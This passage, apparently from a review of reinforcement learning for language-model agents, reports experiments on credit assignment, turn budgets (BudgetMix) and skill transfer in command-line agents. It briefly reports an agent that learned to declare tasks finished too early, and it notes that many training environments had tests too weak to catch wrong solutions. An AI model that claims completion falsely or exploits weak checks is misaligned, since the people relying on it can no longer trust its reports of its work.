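If agents make careless early decisions because a final reward gives too little information about them, rewarding each turn should help. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues could reward every move by its exact value, which largely removed the weakness under tight turn limits. GiGPO, which compares turns that start from the same state, also helped the 4B model. With a quarter of the turns, it reached 38.4%, compared with 38.5% for PPO, 28.7% for GRPO and 30.3% without training. For the 8B model, GiGPO reached 34.6%, barely above the 34.0% without training, while PPO still reached 40.4%.

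GiGPO and PPO made little difference on BFCL. With a quarter of the turns, the 4B model scored 3.4% with GiGPO and 4.2% with PPO, close to the untrained model's 3.0%. In DeepCoder-MT, both left it about 5 points below the untrained model. GiGPO needs states that recur, as they constantly do in FrozenLake, but two agents rarely write the same program. A strong commercial model asked to grade each action also failed to provide consistently useful signals across tasks. Finer credit therefore improves decisions where the signal is accurate, and accurate signals are hardest to get in the realistic environments.

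Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called BudgetMix, which changes the turn limit but not the reward. For each group of attempts, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt includes the limit and the number of turns remaining. An attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward, so when turns are scarce, the agent loses its reward if it starts carelessly.

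Across the four environments, both model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points when agents had a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 1.3 with all of them. In DeepCoder-MT, the 4B model trained with GRPO scored 38.1% at the tightest limit with BudgetMix, compared with 29.2% with ordinary training and 34.0% before training. With BudgetMix, the quality of the model's single decisions held steady or rose slightly during training, so long attempts can improve without the decline seen under ordinary training.

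Part of this gain comes from practising the test conditions. In ordinary training the prompt always states the same turn limit, so an agent can ignore it, just as agents trained with fixed tool descriptions stopped reading them. Yang found a similar effect in single responses. Training under a short token limit taught models to finish in time, while training under a long one could make them write more and finish less often. BudgetMix has only been shown to help with new turn limits, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether its agents could move between unrelated environments such as ALFWorld and WebShop.

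### Old skills in a new order

Yao, Pang and colleagues explain transfer in a way that fits these results in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026). They distinguish skills, such as writing a correct search command, from behaviours that span several turns, such as checking the result before declaring a task finished. In their view, pretraining and imitation supply the skills, and reinforcement learning shapes the behaviours that select and order those skills. An agent should then generalise to a new task if it already has the skills the task needs. They call this agentic compositional generalization.

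To test it, they compared an 8-billion-parameter agent's attempts at 589 command-line tasks before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 marked which of 60 skills appeared in each attempt. Skills that tended to occur together before training still did so afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two patterns. The pattern of which tasks drew on similar skills changed much more, with a correlation of 0.27. They did not compare two runs of the same agent, which might also differ a good deal. They also found that 12 behaviours predicted success fairly well (0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), while the skills hardly predicted it. But the labels record only whether a skill appeared, not whether the agent used it correctly, so this is weak evidence about how much skill matters.

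Their training recipe, RIVER, is based on the idea that the reward determines which behaviours an agent learns. It starts with TMax, a collection of about 15,000 synthetic command-line environments. An automatic review found faults in more than 60% of them, such as tests too weak to detect a wrong solution. The researchers removed these, along with tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, and kept about 3,500. They then added a small penalty for repetition, subtracting 0.05 from the advantage of any turn whose command and output both closely matched those of an earlier turn.

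They also tried rewarding the agent for checking its work before finishing, which was among the best predictors of success. Unlike the penalty for repetition, this reward didn't improve the agent's scores, even though the agent checked more often, so a behaviour that predicts success doesn't necessarily cause it.

The full recipe raised the 8B model's average score on four command-line benchmarks from 5.7 to 19.4, compared with 12.5 after imitation alone. In models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, gains from training on the filtered environments were on average 106% larger than TMax's on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. Yao and colleagues took TMax's scores from the TMax report and changed some details of the training setup, so filtering may not account for all of the difference.

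The most relevant experiment for transfer restricted the training to some of eight subject areas. About 300 held-out tasks covered all eight.

| Areas in training | Held-out tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 32.3 |
| 2 (debugging and systems) | 49.2 |
| 4 | 53.6 |
| 6 | 55.2 |
| 8 | 53.9 |

After training only on debugging and systems tasks, the agent gained an average of 17 points in the six other areas and 14 in the two it had trained on. Some areas had only about 30 test tasks, so the figures for individual areas are rough, but this is much more transfer than the 7% or 8% that carried over in Xi and colleagues' experiments. However, the areas share a command line, a harness and a source of tasks, so they are closer to new tasks in one environment than to a move from ALFWorld to WebShop. An agent that can already use the command line has most of the skills needed for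 all of them.

Yao and colleagues also varied the skills models had before reinforcement learning. They trained two models to imitate about 13,600 attempts each, one using a narrow range of tasks and the other a wide range. The models scored about the same at first, but after identical reinforcement learning, the one trained on the wider range scored clearly higher. In another set of environments, which gave partial credit, an agent that had first imitated the narrow range improved on its training tasks but got worse on the outside benchmarks, because it had learned to declare tasks finished too early. An agent that had first imitated the wide range improved on both with the same rewards.

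However, a model that has learned separate skills may still be unable to combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that, on synthetic single-response problems, reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on new combinations by 10.0 points, while training on chains of operations raised it by 37.8. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that gains on separate mathematical skills did not reliably carry over to problems that combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), training extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the model had already imitated some two-part solutions. Recombining skills also seems to have limits. A model in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) went from almost no success to 60–70% on new combinations of simulation skills, but stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion.

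This account explains why a search agent did well in WebShop, where it could reuse its skill at writing queries. It explains losses less easily, since an agent that keeps all its skills should not get worse at shopping after training in a grid world. The most likely explanation within the theory is that bad habits transfer too. Yao and colleagues found that training on two areas also changed the agent's habits in the other six, and a habit of finishing early or waiting for a list of valid actions could spread in the same way.
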